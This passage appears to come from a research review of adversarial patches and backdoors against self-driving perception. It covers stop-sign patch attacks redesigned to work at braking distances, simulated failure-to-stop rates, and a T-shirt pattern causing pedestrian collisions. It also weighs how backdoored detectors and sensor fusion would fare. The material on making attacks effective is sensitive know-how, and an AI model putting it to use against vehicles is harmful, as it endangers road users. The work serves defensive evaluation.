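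None of the original attacks made the car cross the stop line in cases where it normally stopped for an unaltered sign. The most successful attack had an average ASR of 71.2% over all distances, but the detector it targeted, YOLOv2, also missed every unaltered sign more than 20 metres away. An unaltered stop sign would have an "ASR" of 66% by the same calculation, so the patch added only about five percentage points.

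The attacks were least effective at the distances where the car most needed to detect the sign. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance was about 15 metres. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches, focusing on distances between the point where the sign first becomes detectable and the last point where the car can still stop. They also weighted the sign's apparent sizes to match a real approach. The next table shows the results.

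| Attack and detector | ASR over all distances, original and redesigned | ASR where the car must react, original and redesigned | Runs in which the car failed to stop, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 71.2%, 87.8% | 33.1%, 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 33.8%, 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 26.6%, 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

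The 10% result required a further change to the patch. The first row shows an ASR of 71.2% and no failures, while the last row shows an ASR of 62.3% and failures in most runs at the higher speeds. The ASR where the car must react predicts these outcomes better than the overall ASR. The comparison is approximate because the detectors and speeds differ.

The attack's success also depends on how hard the car can brake. In a separate test with YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, the original attack never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car failed to stop in 20% of runs with one set of tracking settings and in 50% with another. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to react at a distance where the patch works best.

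In the same paper, an existing attack caused harm without a redesign. A T-shirt with an adversarial pattern led to collisions with a simulated pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. With YOLOv5, the collision rate was 0% at 25 miles per hour, 10% at 30 and 60% at 35. The shirt and detector were the same at all three speeds, so an ASR for the detector alone could not have shown the difference in collision rates.

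Ten simulation runs give only a rough estimate, since zero failures in ten is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. The simulator also hid the sign at random in each frame. On a real road, misses tend to persist from frame to frame, so the tracker would lose the sign more easily. The original attacks might be more dangerous than they appeared in the simulation.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test of stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other. They say system-level tests are rare in research on self-driving cars because a suitable vehicle costs about $250,000 and even a simulation takes considerable work to set up. All the drone attacks in the survey they used for comparison had system-level tests.

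### Low precision with little effect on driving

Detection scores can also exaggerate the danger. Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked two models that detect objects in 3D from pairs of camera images. One type of attack made tiny changes to every pixel, and the other put a patch in the scene. Planning software then chose a path based on the detected objects, and Zhang checked whether that path would lead to a collision.

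The thesis measured how often the software found a path, how often the path caused a collision and how often the car reached its goal safely. It found that changes in detection precision and driving safety were "decoupled", so a large fall in precision did not necessarily mean a large fall in safety.

Zhang traces this to phantom objects. The pixel attacks often made the detector report objects beside the road, which greatly reduced precision but hardly affected the planned path. A single phantom car in the lane ahead could cause an emergency stop while barely changing the average score.

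This test gives weaker evidence about driving than the stop-sign simulations do. The software planned a path from recorded images, and the car's movement did not produce new ones. The results therefore do not show whether the detector would recover as the car moved, or whether small errors would build up.

### What carries over to backdoors

The tracking and braking results should carry over to backdoors because the software that runs after the detector receives only the detector's output. A missing box has the same effect on the tracker whether an adversarial patch or a backdoor caused it. A backdoor that hides a stop sign in isolated frames would probably fail for the same reason as the original patches.

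The success rates of adversarial patches at different distances do not carry over to backdoors, so the early failures with stop signs are poor evidence that backdoors would fail too. Ma and colleagues argue that adversarial patches are sensitive to angle, distance and movement because their patterns depend on a particular model. A backdoor can use an ordinary object, and the attacker can include training examples of it at the distances where the car must react. In the T-shirt study, 50 additional photographs were enough to improve the result.

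The opposite is also possible, because a small trigger may be unreadable until the car is close, while an adversarial pattern can cover the entire sign. To find out, researchers would need to measure a backdoor's ASR separately at each distance and use those rates in a closed-loop simulation, as Wang and colleagues did for patches.

Only one of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues is a backdoor. It targeted a model that converts camera images directly into driving commands. The trigger was on a roadside billboard, and the attack's developers tested it in a driving simulation. The model had no separate object detector or tracker, so it may behave considerably differently from the pipelines described here.

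### Protection from other sensors

A second sensor can compensate for a backdoored camera detector, depending on how the system combines their detections. Suppose the camera misses a car carrying the trigger 95% of the time, while a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, independently misses it 5% of the time. If the system accepts an object that either sensor finds, it misses the car in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of cases. If it requires both sensors to find the object, it misses the car in 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 95.25% of cases.

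For phantom objects, requiring the sensors to agree works better, because it removes a phantom that appears only in the camera's detections, whereas accepting a detection from either sensor lets it through. A backdoor that adds objects and one that removes them can therefore have very different effects on the same vehicle, even at the same ASR.

Another part of Zhang's thesis describes a method for detecting attacks on sensors by comparing depth measured by a lidar with depth calculated from two cameras. This method would miss a backdoor because the two depths would still agree. The sensors record the scene correctly, and the error arises only when the detector interprets the image. To detect a backdoor, a check would have to compare the objects that each sensor's software reports.

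Lidar can confirm that a car or a person is in the road, but it measures shape and distance, so it is of little use for reading the number on a speed limit sign. Combined sensors can also fail together. The survey by Shen and colleagues includes attacks that used specially shaped objects to fool systems with several sensors.

There is still little evidence from real vehicles. In the lane-detection tests by Han and colleagues, a physical trigger made a backdoored ground vehicle mistake a right turn for a left turn. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no known poisoning attacks on autonomous vehicles outside research. A successful attack might be hard to recognise afterwards, since the model would work normally once the trigger was gone.
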